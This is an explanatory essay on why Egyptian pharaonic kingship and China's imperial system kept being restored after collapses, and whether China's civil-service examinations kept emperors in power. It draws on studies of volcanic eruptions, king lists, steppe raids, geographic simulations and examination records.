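In the 1990s Butzer argued against climate as the cause, but he later partly accepted it. The 2012 paper calls it "possible but unproven" that Nile failures helped to trigger the collapse, but then says that they probably caused a severe food crisis. It also describes at least 160 years of earlier weakening, including the loss of trade with Byblos, a port in modern Lebanon. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because nobody has dated the low floods closely enough to show that they brought the government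 down, though they probably made its weak position worse.

### Restoring the old form

A family at Thebes, in the south, reunited Egypt by war. It had taken full royal titles while it controlled only part of the country, and after several campaigns it defeated Herakleopolis around 2000 BCE, beginning the Middle Kingdom.

The new kings revived the form of the old monarchy long before they regained its power. Amenemhat I, a vizier who had seized the throne, built a pyramid partly out of blocks from Old Kingdom monuments. But he relied on provincial warlords, and he was assassinated. Provincial governors kept considerable power until about 1850 BCE, when a later king phased out their office.

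Many scholars have read the *Prophecies of Neferti* as propaganda for Amenemhat I. In the story, a sage at an Old Kingdom court foretells chaos and a southern king who will end it, called Ameny, a short form of Amenemhat. Müller-Wollermann notes a newer argument that the text dates from the Eighteenth Dynasty, centuries after Amenemhat's reign. If so, it is better evidence of how later Egyptians remembered the restoration than of how he won support.

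The Middle Kingdom also broke up, and from about 1640 BCE the Hyksos, kings of Near Eastern origin, ruled the north from the Delta. They took Egyptian throne names and called themselves sons of Re, the sun god. A rival dynasty held Thebes. Its king Ahmose, whose reign the UCLA Encyclopedia of Egyptology dates to 1548–1523 BCE, drove the Hyksos out. He was the second Theban king to reunite Egypt, and his reign began the New Kingdom.

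Temples helped to preserve the kingship, but rich temples could become its rivals. Butzer describes a strike by the royal tomb-builders in the twelfth century BCE, when their wages and food had not arrived. Grain prices rose to eight times their usual level, and sometimes to 24 times. When the next king came to the throne, the workers were paid by the high priest's representatives instead of by the royal treasury. About forty years later, a high priest had himself depicted at the same size as the king. By the end of the dynasty, priests with their own troops had taken over much of the king's authority.

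### What the king lists left out

Much of the evidence for an unbroken kingship comes from the kings themselves. Around 1290–1279 BCE, Seti I had a list of 76 royal names, ending with his own, carved in his temple at Abydos. *The Abydos King List*, a guide from the American Research Center in Egypt, explains that the carving belonged to a ritual in which the king offered bread and beer to his royal ancestors. The list's makers included only the kings they thought worthy of the offering.

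The Abydos king list omits eighteen kings of Herakleopolis and the first four kings of the Theban dynasty that defeated them. It also omits every king of the Second Intermediate Period, both Hyksos and Egyptian, so Ahmose directly follows Amenemhat IV, who reigned more than two centuries earlier. Hatshepsut, a woman who ruled as king, is missing too, as are Akhenaten, who tried to replace the traditional gods, and his immediate successors.

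The Turin King List, a papyrus from the same period, is much fuller. Pharaoh.se's *The king lists of Ancient Egypt* counts 223 kings on it, including short-lived ones whom the temple carvings ignored. The Egyptians therefore had better information than Seti's list suggests, and someone chose which kings to leave out. Modern knowledge of the succession also depends on such lists, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *List of Rulers of Ancient Egypt and Nubia*.

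Royal titles, temple scenes and pyramids show independently that later kings copied earlier ones, so the continuity was not an illusion. But the lists obscure how often this copying followed a long gap and how many rivals claimed the same title at once. They may also have made restoration easier, since a new king could join a line that appeared unbroken.

### Foreign pharaohs

Later conquerors usually adopted the role of pharaoh. The kings of Kush, in what is now Sudan, took control of Egypt in the eighth century BCE and ruled as the Twenty-fifth Dynasty. They built at Egyptian temples and wrote in an old-fashioned style. Their king Shabaka had a religious text carved in stone because, he said, worms had eaten the original. When Cambyses of Persia conquered Egypt, an Egyptian official named Udjahorresnet composed a pharaoh's throne name for him. Cambyses's successor Darius built a temple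 in the Kharga oasis.

It is hard to tell how much of this the foreign rulers wanted for themselves. Egyptian priests had to perform the rites in a king's name, and would name whoever held power. For a conqueror, accepting the role was an easy way to gain the cooperation of temples that owned land, kept records and influenced farmers.

The Greek Ptolemies depended openly on this bargain. Assemblies of priests issued decrees, including the one on the Rosetta Stone, that praised the king for his gifts to the temples. Egyptians who rejected Greek rule also kept kingship. When Thebes rebelled in 207 BCE, the rebels crowned their own pharaohs and held out for about twenty years.

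### Eruptions, floods and revolts

Enough dated documents survive from the Ptolemaic period to test whether bad floods caused political trouble. Manning, Ludlow and colleagues did this in *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* (2017), using volcanic eruptions, which Egyptian politics could not have caused. A large eruption puts sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. The cooling weakens the summer rains in Ethiopia that feed the Nile flood. Sulphate layers in Greenland and Antarctic ice record when these eruptions happened.

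Nile floods measured in Egypt between 622 and 1902 CE averaged 22 centimetres lower in years with large volcanic eruptions, based on 60 eruptions. The drop was larger when only stronger eruptions were counted. In the Ptolemaic period, floods also tended to be worse in eruption years, according to descriptions covering 96 years, mostly from papyri. This evidence is much weaker because only eight of the 96 were eruption years.

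Between 297 and 38 BCE there were 16 eruption years and ten recorded revolts against the Ptolemies. Three revolts began in an eruption year, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and five more began within two years of an eruption. Three of the nine wars with the Seleucids, the rival Greek dynasty in the Near East, ended in an eruption year, but eruptions had no significant link with when the wars began.

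Volcanic eruptions may have contributed to unrest by weakening the Nile flood, as the reign of Ptolemy III illustrates. In 245 BCE, two years after one eruption and a year before another, unrest at home forced him to break off a successful campaign that had taken him as far as Babylon. A decree of 238 BCE mentions failed floods in the preceding years and thanks him for importing grain at great expense.

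The samples are small. Two of nine priestly decrees fell in eruption years, and moving either by a year would remove most of that pattern. The researchers also compared each kind of event with every year from eight before an eruption to eight after, so a few results should look significant by chance. Chance could explain the scattered rises in land sales one, four, five and seven years after eruptions, but it is unlikely to explain the peak in revolts two years after, which had a p-value below 0.001.

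Manning and colleagues treat low floods as a trigger for revolt alongside heavy taxes, military costs and hostility between Egyptians and Greeks. Their study makes it more plausible that low floods also weakened the Old Kingdom, but it can't show that they did. The Ptolemies faced ten revolts, none of which ended the dynasty.

### The end of the pharaohs

Rome had been able to decide Egypt's fate since 168 BCE, when a Roman envoy ordered an invading Seleucid king to leave and the king obeyed. Manning and colleagues list failed floods, famine, plague and abandoned land in Egypt by the 40s BCE, around the time of the volcanic eruption of 44 BCE, one of the largest of the past 2,500 years. But Egypt lost its independence because Octavian defeated Cleopatra's fleet at Actium in 31 BCE and annexed the country the following year.

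After the Roman conquest, no independent pharaoh returned. Rome's emperors governed Egypt through an appointed prefect with Roman troops, and they had a strong reason to keep it because its grain helped feed the city of Rome. Priests still depicted the emperors as pharaohs, but the emperors depended on them far less than the Ptolemies had, and Augustus took over much of the temples' land. As the temples grew poorer, fewer people learned the old scripts, and in the fourth century Christian emperors turned against the temples.

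The last dated hieroglyphic inscription, on the island of Philae in the far south, is from 394 CE. Priests there used demotic, a simpler Egyptian script, until 452, and the emperor Justinian closed the temple in the 530s. Egypt had independent rulers again from the ninth century, and several ran strong central governments along the Nile. They ruled as Muslim emirs, caliphs and sultans, and by then nobody could read the texts from which earlier conquerors had learned how to be pharaohs.

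## Why was China's empire rebuilt after each dynasty fell?

From 221 BCE until the empire ended in 1912, whenever a dynasty fell, a new one eventually ruled the whole country, sometimes after a period of division. Three things probably helped. The northern plain gave one state the resources to conquer the others, raids from the steppe made a single large army useful, and each new dynasty could reuse the previous one's laws, registers and claim to rule. Researchers disagree about how much each mattered.

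| Period | Who ruled | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 221–206 BCE | Qin | Revolts began a year after the first emperor died |
| 202 BCE–220 CE | Han (interrupted by the Xin, 9–23) | Warlords divided the country after a great revolt |
| 220–589 | Rival states, except for a generation of unity under the Western Jin after 280 | The Sui conquered the south |
| 581–618 | Sui | Revolts followed failed wars in Korea |
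| 618–907 | Tang | Military governors took over the provinces, and one deposed the last emperor |
| 907–979 | Five short dynasties in the north and about ten kingdoms elsewhere | The Song conquered them one by one |
| 960–1279 | Song (only in the south after 1127) | The Mongols conquered the south |
| 1279–1368 | Yuan, a Mongol dynasty | Rebels drove the Mongols back to the steppe |
| 1368–1644 | Ming | Rebels took Beijing, and the Manchus took it from them |
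| 1644–1912 | Qing, a Manchu dynasty | Most provinces broke away and the court abdicated |

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, count China as united for 1,142 of the 2,132 years. Ko and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, count 1,418. The difference probably comes from how the two papers classify dynasties such as the Song, which ruled most of the country but not all of it.

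### Two short dynasties and their heirs

The Qin lasted only fifteen years, but most of their system of government survived. They divided the country into counties under appointed officials, registered households for tax and labour, and enforced a detailed written law. When Liu Bang, the rebel leader who became the first Han emperor, entered the Qin capital, his aide Xiao He went straight to the archives and collected the laws, maps and registers. Han statutes that archaeologists found in a tomb from about 186 BCE closely resemble the Qin ones.

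The Han mainly changed how much they asked of people and whom they shared power with. They cut the land tax to a fifteenth of the harvest and later to a thirtieth. They also gave more than half the country to kings, at first Liu Bang's allies and then his relatives. Seven of these kings rebelled in 154 BCE, and the court then took away most of the kings' powers. Sharing power with local landowners lasted longer. Governors came from other provinces but hired their staff from prominent local families. From the late second century BCE the court also sponsored the teaching of Confucian texts, which gave officials in distant provinces a common education.

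The Han also shaped how later generations remembered the Qin. According to the Han historian Sima Qian, the first revolt began when conscripts delayed by rain rebelled because the penalty for lateness was death. Under Qin statutes discovered in 1975, labourers who arrived late faced only a reprimand or a fine. Those rules may not have applied to soldiers, but the Han had good reason to make their predecessors look brutal.

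The Sui and Tang repeated much of this pattern eight centuries later. The first Sui emperor reunited the country in 589 and issued a new law code. His son used enormous numbers of labourers to build canals and attacked Goguryeo, a kingdom in Korea and Manchuria, three times between 612 and 614. Revolts followed, and Li Yuan, a Sui general related to the emperor, founded the Tang in 618. The Tang kept the Sui capital, ministries and system of land allotments. The Tang code of 653 has the same twelve sections as the Sui code and about as many articles.

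The Tang differed from the Sui mainly in how far emperors exceeded the rules. The official demands were similar, since the Sui had already limited ordinary labour duty to twenty days a year. Like the Sui, the second Tang emperor invaded Goguryeo and failed, but he used a much smaller army in his 645 campaign and withdrew before winter, and his dynasty lasted another 262 years.

A dynasty that unified China and soon collapsed did not always leave its successors a working government. The Western Jin reunited the country in 280, fell into civil war among their own princes within a generation, and lost the north to invaders. No dynasty like the Han or Tang followed, and China stayed divided for more than 250 years.

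### The Mandate of Heaven

The Zhou, who overthrew the Shang kings around 1046 BCE, had to explain why rebels deserved to rule. They said that Heaven gives the right to rule to a family that governs well and takes it away from one that abuses its power, a doctrine known as the Mandate of Heaven. Subjects owed obedience to a strong dynasty because Heaven had chosen it, but when floods, famines and revolts accumulated, a rebel could claim that Heaven had withdrawn its choice.

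Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) point out in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes of Chinese dynastic collapse* that anyone who seized power had thereby shown that he held the Mandate of Heaven, so rebels had good reason to claim the throne rather than abolish it. New dynasties also wrote the official histories of the ones they replaced, and these often blame the last emperors for losing Heaven's favour. Much of the evidence on why dynasties fell therefore comes from people who benefited when they did.

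Belief in the Mandate of Heaven may also have helped new dynasties to settle in. Gao and colleagues studied warfare in the years surrounding 25 dynastic endings between 850 and 1911. They found that it peaked in the year of the ending and mostly fell to lower levels after about two years, and they suggest that the belief made people readier to accept the winner. But historians often date the end of a dynasty to its rival's victory, and fighting would usually drop after a victory whatever people believed.

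The Mandate of Heaven alone cannot explain unity. It was more than eight centuries old when the Qin unified China, and rival states had fought one another for much of that time. It also did not always stop two emperors from coexisting. In 1005 the Song emperor made a treaty with the emperor of the Liao, a dynasty that ruled to the north, and the two courts kept the peace for more than a century. Chen and Ma treat the ideal of a single ruler as one of three causes, together with geography and direct rule through appointed officials.

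### The threat from the steppe

Ko and colleagues trace China's unity to the threat from nomads on the grasslands north of the Great Wall. Nomad cavalry could outmanoeuvre Chinese infantry, and the nomads had no cities for a Chinese army to capture. When they were losing, they could retreat into the grassland with their herds. The threat was severe and came from one direction. A small northern state would struggle to pay for a permanent defence, but an empire could fund one with taxes from the safer south.

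The location of capitals fits this theory. Chang'an and Beijing, both near the northern frontier and far from the richest farmland, served as capital for 84% of the years that Ko and colleagues count as unified. The theory also predicts that more raids lead to more unity, which they could test.

One study used records of nomad attacks for each decade from 220 BCE to 1839. An extra attack lowered the chance that China was united in the same decade by 1.2 percentage points, but raised the chance in the next decade by 2.0 points. This makes sense if raids weaken existing governments but favour large ones afterwards. Unity in one decade also makes unity in the next more likely, so the effect builds up over time. In the long run, one more attack per decade went with a 6.3-point higher chance of unity, or 8.3 points in a model that also allowed unity to affect the number of attacks.

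China faced about 2.5 attacks per decade on average, so these figures imply that raids raised the chance of unity by roughly 16 to 21 percentage points. China was united in 59% of the decades. If the relationship held down to zero attacks, it would still have been united in about 40% of them. The steppe could therefore be an important cause of China's unity and still leave most of it unexplained.

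The direction of cause is also hard to establish, because a unified empire might expand to the edge of the steppe and provoke attacks. Ko and colleagues tried to address this with weather data, building on Bai and Kung (2011), who found that nomads attacked more often in decades with more droughts and less often in decades with more floods on the Yellow River. Drought killed the herds, and hungry nomads raided their farming neighbours. When Ko and colleagues used only the variation in attacks that droughts and floods could predict, the estimated long-run effect rose to 20 points per attack.

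That larger estimate is not very reliable, as they acknowledge. The drought records come from the Central Plain of northern China, so those droughts also ruined Chinese harvests and could have affected unity independently of the nomads.

Chen and Ma offer some independent support. Using data on regimes and wars from 221 BCE to 1911, they found that wars with nomads and internal rebellions strengthened unity, while wars between farming states entrenched division.

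### The northern plain

Another explanation is geographic. The geographer Jared Diamond argued that mountains and jagged coasts kept Europe divided, while China had few such barriers. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is much more mountainous than Europe. Even south of the Great Wall, more than 33% of the land is over 1,000 metres high, compared with about 6% of Europe.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that the location of the mountains matters more than how much mountainous land there is. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Europe's main farming regions from one another, while China's highest ground lies in the south and west, away from the northern plain. They tested this with a simulation that divided the world into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk, and started each one as an independent state in 1000 BCE.

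The simulation then ran in five-year steps until 1500. Hexagons with good farmland were more likely to be drawn into war. The state with more total farm output usually won and took the disputed hexagon, although rough terrain, heat and cold made conquest harder. Hexagons on a state's border sometimes broke away. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity with an index that equals 1 when one state holds a whole region and approaches 0 when many small states share it.

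China's index passed 0.5 after about 300 steps, equivalent to 500 CE, and came close to 1 by the end. Europe's was still about 0.2. When the researchers removed all the obstacles to conquest, China still united sooner, because its best farmland lies close together. China also united sooner when they restored the obstacles and made all land equally fertile. The two regions united at a similar pace only when the researchers removed both differences.

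The simulation is good evidence that geography made a large Chinese state likely. It is weaker evidence about why the empire kept coming back, because the simulated states have no coups, peasant revolts or disputed successions. Simulated China grows steadily towards unity and tends to stay united, while the real China united seven centuries earlier and then fell apart several times.

Holding the northern plain was not enough to reunite the empire. The Northern Wei, a dynasty of steppe origin, united the north in 439 and ruled it for almost a century without conquering the south. The Jurchen Jin dynasty held the plain from the late 1120s until the Mongols destroyed the dynasty in 1234, and the Song survived in the south throughout. Rivers, wet rice fields and a southern navy could stop a northern cavalry army.

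Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note that all ten dynasties that controlled most of China began north of the Yangzi. The Ming fit this pattern only loosely, because their founder was born north of the river but conquered the country from Nanjing, on the southern bank.

The steppe and the plain do not explain why the periods of division became shorter. The plain was there throughout, but after 1279 the country did not split for long again until the twentieth century. Ko and colleagues admit that their theory does not cover this change. Chinese historians often credit stronger institutions, especially the examinations that selected officials and weakened the great local families.

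### Why nobody rebuilt Rome in the West

Western Europe is the natural comparison, because Rome and the Han ruled empires of similar size. Justinian, the emperor in Constantinople, reconquered Italy and North Africa in the sixth century, but his successors soon lost much of this territory. Charlemagne's empire covered France, much of Italy and central Europe around 800, but broke up under his heirs. Ko and colleagues count 37 states in Europe in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300.

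Ko and colleagues explain Europe's division by the direction of the threats it faced. Charlemagne's successors faced Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Muslim raiders from the south. One distant court could not respond to them all, so local rulers who could defend their own region gained support. But the raids faded after the eleventh century and the number of states kept rising, so something else must have kept Europe divided later. Ko and colleagues point to the independent cities and the papacy, both of which had grown strong while no emperor could control them.

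The historian Walter Scheidel puts more weight on taxation in *Escape from Rome* (2019). The Germanic kings who took over Roman provinces paid their followers largely in land, and the Roman system of registers and taxes decayed. Later kings had to rely on lords who kept their own soldiers and revenue. Conquerors from the steppe also ruled a settled population in northern China, but they preserved or restored its registration. The Northern Wei began a new system of land allotments and household registers in the 480s, and the Sui inherited it a century later.

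This account fits what happened after the Qin and the Sui, since in both cases the next dynasty took over working records, but it doesn't exclude the other explanations. The states of northern China may have kept their registers because they needed large armies against the steppe, and the flat plain made it easier for officials to count people. With only one China and one western Europe to compare, we can't tell which of these differences was decisive.

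### How dynasties fell

The armies that defended the northern frontier could also overthrow the dynasty that paid for them. By the 750s the Tang general An Lushan commanded more than a third of the frontier troops. He rebelled in 755, and the court needed eight years and foreign cavalry to defeat the revolt. To end it, the court let several rebel generals stay on as governors. Some of them passed their posts to their sons, appointed their own officials and sent little or no tax to the capital. The court regained some control in the early ninth century, but a huge revolt in the 870s and 880s ruined the court, and in 907 a former rebel who had become a governor took the throne.

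The late Ming crisis began with a shortage of money. The court raised taxes to fight the Manchus while cold and drought were destroying harvests, and it often failed to pay its soldiers. It also cut back the postal service to save money, and one of the couriers who lost his job, Li Zicheng, led the rebel army that captured Beijing in 1644. The last Ming emperor hanged himself, and a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight the rebels.

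A dynasty could weaken even during a long peace, as the Qing did. China's population grew from under 150 million to more than 400 million between 1650 and 1850, and Sng argues that the growing economy gave distant officials more to steal. In 1853 news that rebels had captured Wuchang, about 1,000 kilometres from Beijing, took eight days to reach the emperor. Because taxes stayed low, the government's income did not keep up with the population it had to protect.

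Between 1750 and 1780, total Qing tax revenue rose slightly, from 2,633 to 2,769 tonnes of silver, but revenue per head fell from 11.8 to 9.2 grams, according to figures that Ko and colleagues take from Sng's later work. Over the same years, the average for European states rose from 58 to 77 grams per head. Sng finds that the Qing cut back on public goods in the second half of the eighteenth century, before the major revolts that began in 1796. This order supports the idea that weak finances helped cause the revolts and were not just a result of them.

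Ma (2011) argues in *Rock, Scissors, Paper* that a ruler with no rivals and a long time horizon can tax lightly, and that this can keep a dynasty stable. Light taxes gave people less reason to rebel in ordinary years, but they left the court with little money for a war or a famine.

Failures on this scale were extremely destructive. Ko and colleagues list five wars in China before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, and two in Europe, though these death tolls are very uncertain. Most of the victims died of hunger or disease.

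### Volcanoes and dynastic endings

Gao and colleagues tested whether sudden changes in climate helped to end dynasties. They compared the end dates of 68 dynasties in and around China in the first two millennia CE with the dates of 156 volcanic eruptions that left sulphate in polar ice. Large eruptions can weaken the monsoon in China, and the cold summers that follow also damage harvests. For 62 of the 68 dynasties, at least one eruption occurred between ten years before the end date and two years after it.

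Chance could account for much of this figure, because eruptions were common. There were 156 between 1 and 1915 CE, or about one in an average thirteen-year period. If eruptions came at random, about 65% of such periods would contain at least one, so chance would produce about 44 matches out of 68. The actual figure is about 18 endings higher.

Gao and colleagues checked this by moving the 68 endings to random dates 10,000 times. The real dates had more eruptions around them than almost all of the random sets (p = 0.0005). The result also held when they used shorter periods before the endings.

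But the p-value is probably too low, because dynasties often fell in clusters. Two of the regional dynasties of the tenth century ended in 945 and 946, so nearly the same eruptions count for both. The description of the test suggests that its random dates were chosen independently. That would break up the clusters and make the real pattern look more unusual than it was. A fairer test would move each cluster of endings as a group.

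Volcanic eruptions seem to have brought down already weak dynasties more often than strong ones. The eruptions of 1257, 1600 and 1815 were among the largest of the past two thousand years, and no dynasty fell soon after any of them. The Yuan fell in 1368 with no eruption in the preceding decade, but after more warfare than preceded any other dynasty's fall since 850. Dynasties in this period that fell after less warfare tended to fall after larger eruptions. The Ming faced revolt and invasion as well as eruptions in 1637 and 1641.

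### Why the empire did not return after 1912

By 1850 the Qing had ruled for two centuries, and their problems seemed similar to those of earlier dynasties. The Taiping war of 1850 to 1864 was much larger than earlier revolts under the Qing. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, and his followers attacked Confucian temples as well as the Manchus. Most estimates put the dead at twenty million or more. Officials such as Zeng Guofan defeated the rebels with armies raised in their own provinces and funded by a new tax on goods in transit. Zeng disbanded most of his army after the war, but other commanders kept their troops and the provinces kept the tax.

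Foreign wars made the Qing court poorer and discredited it. Britain defeated China in 1842, British and French troops entered Beijing in 1860, and Japan, which had long borrowed from Chinese culture, won a war against China in 1895. In 1901 eleven foreign powers imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver, several times the government's annual revenue. The court then tried to reform, with a modern army, new schools and plans for a constitution. But in 1911 it appointed a cabinet of mostly Manchu nobles, which angered the provincial leaders who had expected a share of power.

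In October 1911 soldiers of the modern army mutinied at Wuchang, and within two months most provinces had declared independence. The court turned to Yuan Shikai, who had trained its best troops. He negotiated with the rebels, arranged the abdication of the six-year-old emperor in February 1912 and became president, whereas in earlier centuries a general in his position would have founded a dynasty.

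Yuan announced in December 1915 that he would become emperor, and Yunnan province rebelled within weeks. Other provinces followed, his senior generals refused to help, and he gave up in March 1916. In July 1917 another general put the last Qing emperor back on the throne for twelve days. These attempts failed partly because of self-interest. Yuan's generals could hope to succeed him as president, but not if his son inherited the throne. Japan also opposed Yuan's plan.

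Before the nineteenth century, the only recognised way to claim rule over all of China was to become emperor. By 1912 many officers, students and merchants had learned from books, newspapers and time abroad that a country could belong to its citizens, and that the strongest states had constitutions. Nationalists also blamed the Manchus for China's defeats. A general could now make a modern-sounding claim to the whole country as president of a republic or leader of a party, without taking the throne.

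Warlords divided China after Yuan's death, but it was still reunited. The Nationalist Party brought much of it back together in 1928, and the Communist Party ruled almost all of the Qing territory after 1949, except for Taiwan and what is now the country of Mongolia. Steppe nomads had not threatened China since the eighteenth century, and its later enemies had come from several directions, often by sea. By Ko and colleagues' reasoning, this should have favoured division. The reunification is therefore easier to explain by the northern plain, the habit of rule through appointed officials, or the belief that China ought to be one country.

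## Did the examination system keep China's emperors on the throne?

The examinations probably made it harder for officials to overthrow an emperor, but they worked slowly and were only one of several reasons emperors became safer. For nearly thirteen centuries the government chose many of its officials by testing them on Confucian texts and literary composition, which gave it a large supply of educated men who owed their careers to the throne. Powerful subjects deposed emperors less often after the tenth century than in the late Tang, but it is unclear whether reigns grew longer, and European kings became safer too. Coups were still common in the ninth century, even though most chief ministers had by then passed the examinations.

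### From nomination to open competition

Under the Han, officials nominated men of good character or talent, who then sat an examination in the capital. After 220 another system became more important, in which a grader in each locality ranked educated men from one to nine. A man's rank decided where he could start in government and how high he could rise. The graders usually came from prominent families and gave high ranks to men from similar families. From the late fifth century the northern dynasties relied less on these ranks and more on examinations.

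In 607 the Sui emperor ordered senior officials to nominate candidates. The first Tang emperor issued a similar order in 622 and added that talented men could put themselves forward without a nomination. This opened the examinations to most men, but few benefited at first. Among elite men who died before 649 and whose epitaphs survive, only 3.8% had passed the examinations. The share rose to 17.6% in the ninth century. Among chief ministers, the share rose from less than 22% to 85%.

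The Song made favouritism harder by having clerks cover the candidates' names and copy out every paper, so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Every three years, candidates who passed a prefectural examination went on to one in the capital and then another at the palace. Printing made books cheaper, and competition grew. About half the candidates passed the prefectural stage in 1009, but only about one in 200 did in 1275. The Ming opened schools in every county and required answers in a fixed form, the eight-legged essay. Under the Ming, about 89 men a year earned the highest degree, the jinshi.

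The Ming government used the examinations to spread official posts across the country. In 1397 all 51 men who passed the palace examination came from the south. The first Ming emperor ordered the execution of several senior officials, read the papers himself and passed 61 more men, all northerners, although the south had done more to put him in power. Later Ming governments set separate quotas for the north, the south and a central region.

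### An unplanned safeguard

Records from the time give little support to the economist Yasheng Huang's argument in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) that the early examinations were a calculated attack on the aristocracy. Chinese historians described fierce arguments over tax reforms, but no surviving Tang source mentions any objection to the order of 622.

The new dynasty had a more ordinary reason to look for candidates. It was four years old, rival rebels still held parts of the country, and many educated men thought government service too dangerous. The central government also had more posts to fill because it had taken over the appointment of prefectural staff. In 624 the emperor tried to revive the old ranking system, but he soon gave up because many great families had moved to the capitals and no longer knew who was talented in their home districts. Letting men nominate themselves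 was an easy way to find recruits.

Emperors seem to have noticed the political value of the examinations much later. In 789 one of them demoted an examiner for passing too many sons of powerful officials. His successors struck such candidates off the pass lists or made them retake the examination. In the 840s the poet Du Mu, whose grandfather had been a chief minister, complained that examiners treated officials' sons like thieves. In 985 a Song emperor cancelled the degrees of several relatives of senior officials, saying that people would suspect favouritism even if the men had passed through talent.

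### How examinations could protect a ruler

The main argument linking the examinations to stability comes from selectorate theory in political science. A ruler depends on a small group of supporters, whom he picks from a larger pool of eligible people. He is safest when the pool is much larger than the group, because he can then replace any supporter who plots against him or asks for too much. The examinations enlarged the pool by opening office to men outside the great families. About 30,000 men held a licence to enter the provincial examinations around 1400. By 1700 about 500,000 did, or one in every 540 people.

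Officials also found it harder to pass on their position. Before about 1200, roughly 49% of ministers got at least one son into government. After the sixteenth century, an average of 5.6% did. Gaps in the records of minor posts could account for some of this drop, but fewer sons became ministers too, and the records of ministers are much more complete.

An emperor's most dangerous enemies, though, were often people who had never sat an examination. Chen and Lin (2026), in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, found that 35.7% of 1,948 rulers between 1046 BCE and 1911 died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4% of these deaths, and relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies caused the rest. Examinations could make a minister replaceable, but they gave an emperor little protection against an uncle or a frontier general. In the ninth century, eunuchs who commanded the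 palace army killed or enthroned several emperors.

The examinations may also have protected the dynasty by giving ambitious families a reason to keep the peace. *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* tests this with the Northern Song reforms that introduced anonymous marking and stopped local officials from recommending candidates. The reforms should have mattered most in prefectures with prominent families, where abuse was most likely. In those prefectures, commoners won a larger share of the passes, and unrest fell compared with other prefectures. This is better evidence than a comparison of whole dynasties, because both groups of prefectures had the same emperors and foreign enemies.

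Being replaceable could be dangerous for officials. Chen, Fan and Huang (2023), in *Noble No More*, followed the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644 and concluded that examinations left the elite more exposed to purges, because no nobility remained to restrain the emperor. The idea is plausible, but their test is weak. It dates the change from 605, although only nominated men could sit the examinations then. It also treats officials who last served in the provinces as commoners and those who last served in the capital as aristocrats, although great families held posts in both.

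### Rich men and poor men in the Ming examinations

The argument about replaceable officials works only if powerful families could not buy or inherit success in the examinations. In *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, Huang and Yang (2022) checked this with records of 12,752 Ming candidates. They used the number of wives as a stand-in for family wealth and the father's official position as a measure of connections. Neither had a significant effect on results at the first two levels, where the marking was strictly anonymous. At the highest level, candidates from wealthier families did worse.

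Huang and Yang suggest that the court may have deliberately marked down the rich to keep people with their own land and money out of the top posts. The result is surprising, and the number of wives is a crude measure of wealth, since a man might also have remarried after a wife died. The sample leaves out everyone who could not afford the years of study. It therefore shows fairly open competition within a broad educated class, which is enough for the replaceability argument, but it does not show that farmers' sons had equal chances.

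Another study, *Favoritism in Meritocracy*, found favouritism at the same stage. Ming candidates from the same prefecture or province as a grand secretary, one of the emperor's most senior advisers, were more likely to get a high grade in the palace examination and to enter the Hanlin Academy, which led to the best careers. Both findings could be right, since examiners might have marked down rich men while helping men from their own region.

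*Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged* traced 24,269 candidates under the Qing and found that a man's chance of high office depended both on how well he did in the examinations and on his ties to powerful examiners. An official with such ties had a patron other than the emperor. This weakens the claim that the examinations made officials depend on the throne alone, though the examiners owed their own positions to the emperor.

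### Examinations compared with parliaments

Huang and Yang see the examinations as China's counterpart to the European parliament. Nobles in medieval Europe often deposed their kings, and parliaments gave the two sides a place to bargain. China's emperors made no such concessions and instead used the examinations to recruit officials who were less able to threaten them.

A comparison of 4,119 rulers in 112 European, Asian and Middle Eastern states from the first to the eighteenth century seems to support the idea that examinations helped rulers stay on the throne. Rulers who held at least one Chinese-style examination reigned 4.8 years longer than those who held none, and rulers who held at least one parliament reigned 4.9 years longer than those who held none. The rulers who held examinations include kings of Korea, which adopted them in 958, and of Vietnam, which adopted them in 1075. Examinations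 were also more strongly associated than parliaments with a lower yearly risk of deposition.

The comparison probably exaggerates both effects because of how it classifies rulers. A king deposed after a year had little time to hold an examination or a parliament, while one who reigned for thirty years had about ten chances to hold an examination, since they took place every three years. Long reigns would therefore be associated with examinations even if examinations did nothing to prolong them. Wars also interrupted the examinations when rulers were in most danger. A fairer test would classify each ruler by whether the institution was already working when he took the throne.

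### The sovereign's dilemma

If emperors became safer, the state may have become weaker as a result. The political scientist Yuhua Wang argues in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (2022) that an elite united enough to strengthen the state can also depose the ruler. To survive, a ruler therefore has to keep the elite divided, and a divided elite will not agree on the taxes and armies a strong state needs. Wang calls this the sovereign's dilemma.

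The Tang is Wang's example of a united elite. Several hundred noble clans married among themselves and dominated high office, and China was the leading power in its part of the world. But coups toppled five of twelve emperors in the late Tang. The rebel armies of Huang Chao, a salt merchant, then wiped out much of this aristocracy in the 880s. Under the Song, according to Wang, the families of high officials came from many places and mostly married close to home, so they were less able to act together against an emperor.

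Wang also gives an example of an emperor keeping the elite divided on purpose. In the eleventh century, Emperor Shenzong backed reformers led by Wang Anshi, who wanted to strengthen the government's finances and army. A minister advised him to keep men of different opinions at court so that nobody would dare to do wrong. Shenzong left opponents of the reforms in office, which strengthened his control over the elite but undermined the reforms.

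Wang's main evidence that the state weakened is the fall in taxation. The government took more than 15% of the economy in the early Song, a level England reached only in the nineteenth century, and almost 1% under the Qing. Estimates of economic output in these periods are uncertain, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Wang concludes that the emperors' pursuit of their own survival had left the state too weak to handle the rebellions and foreign wars of the nineteenth century.

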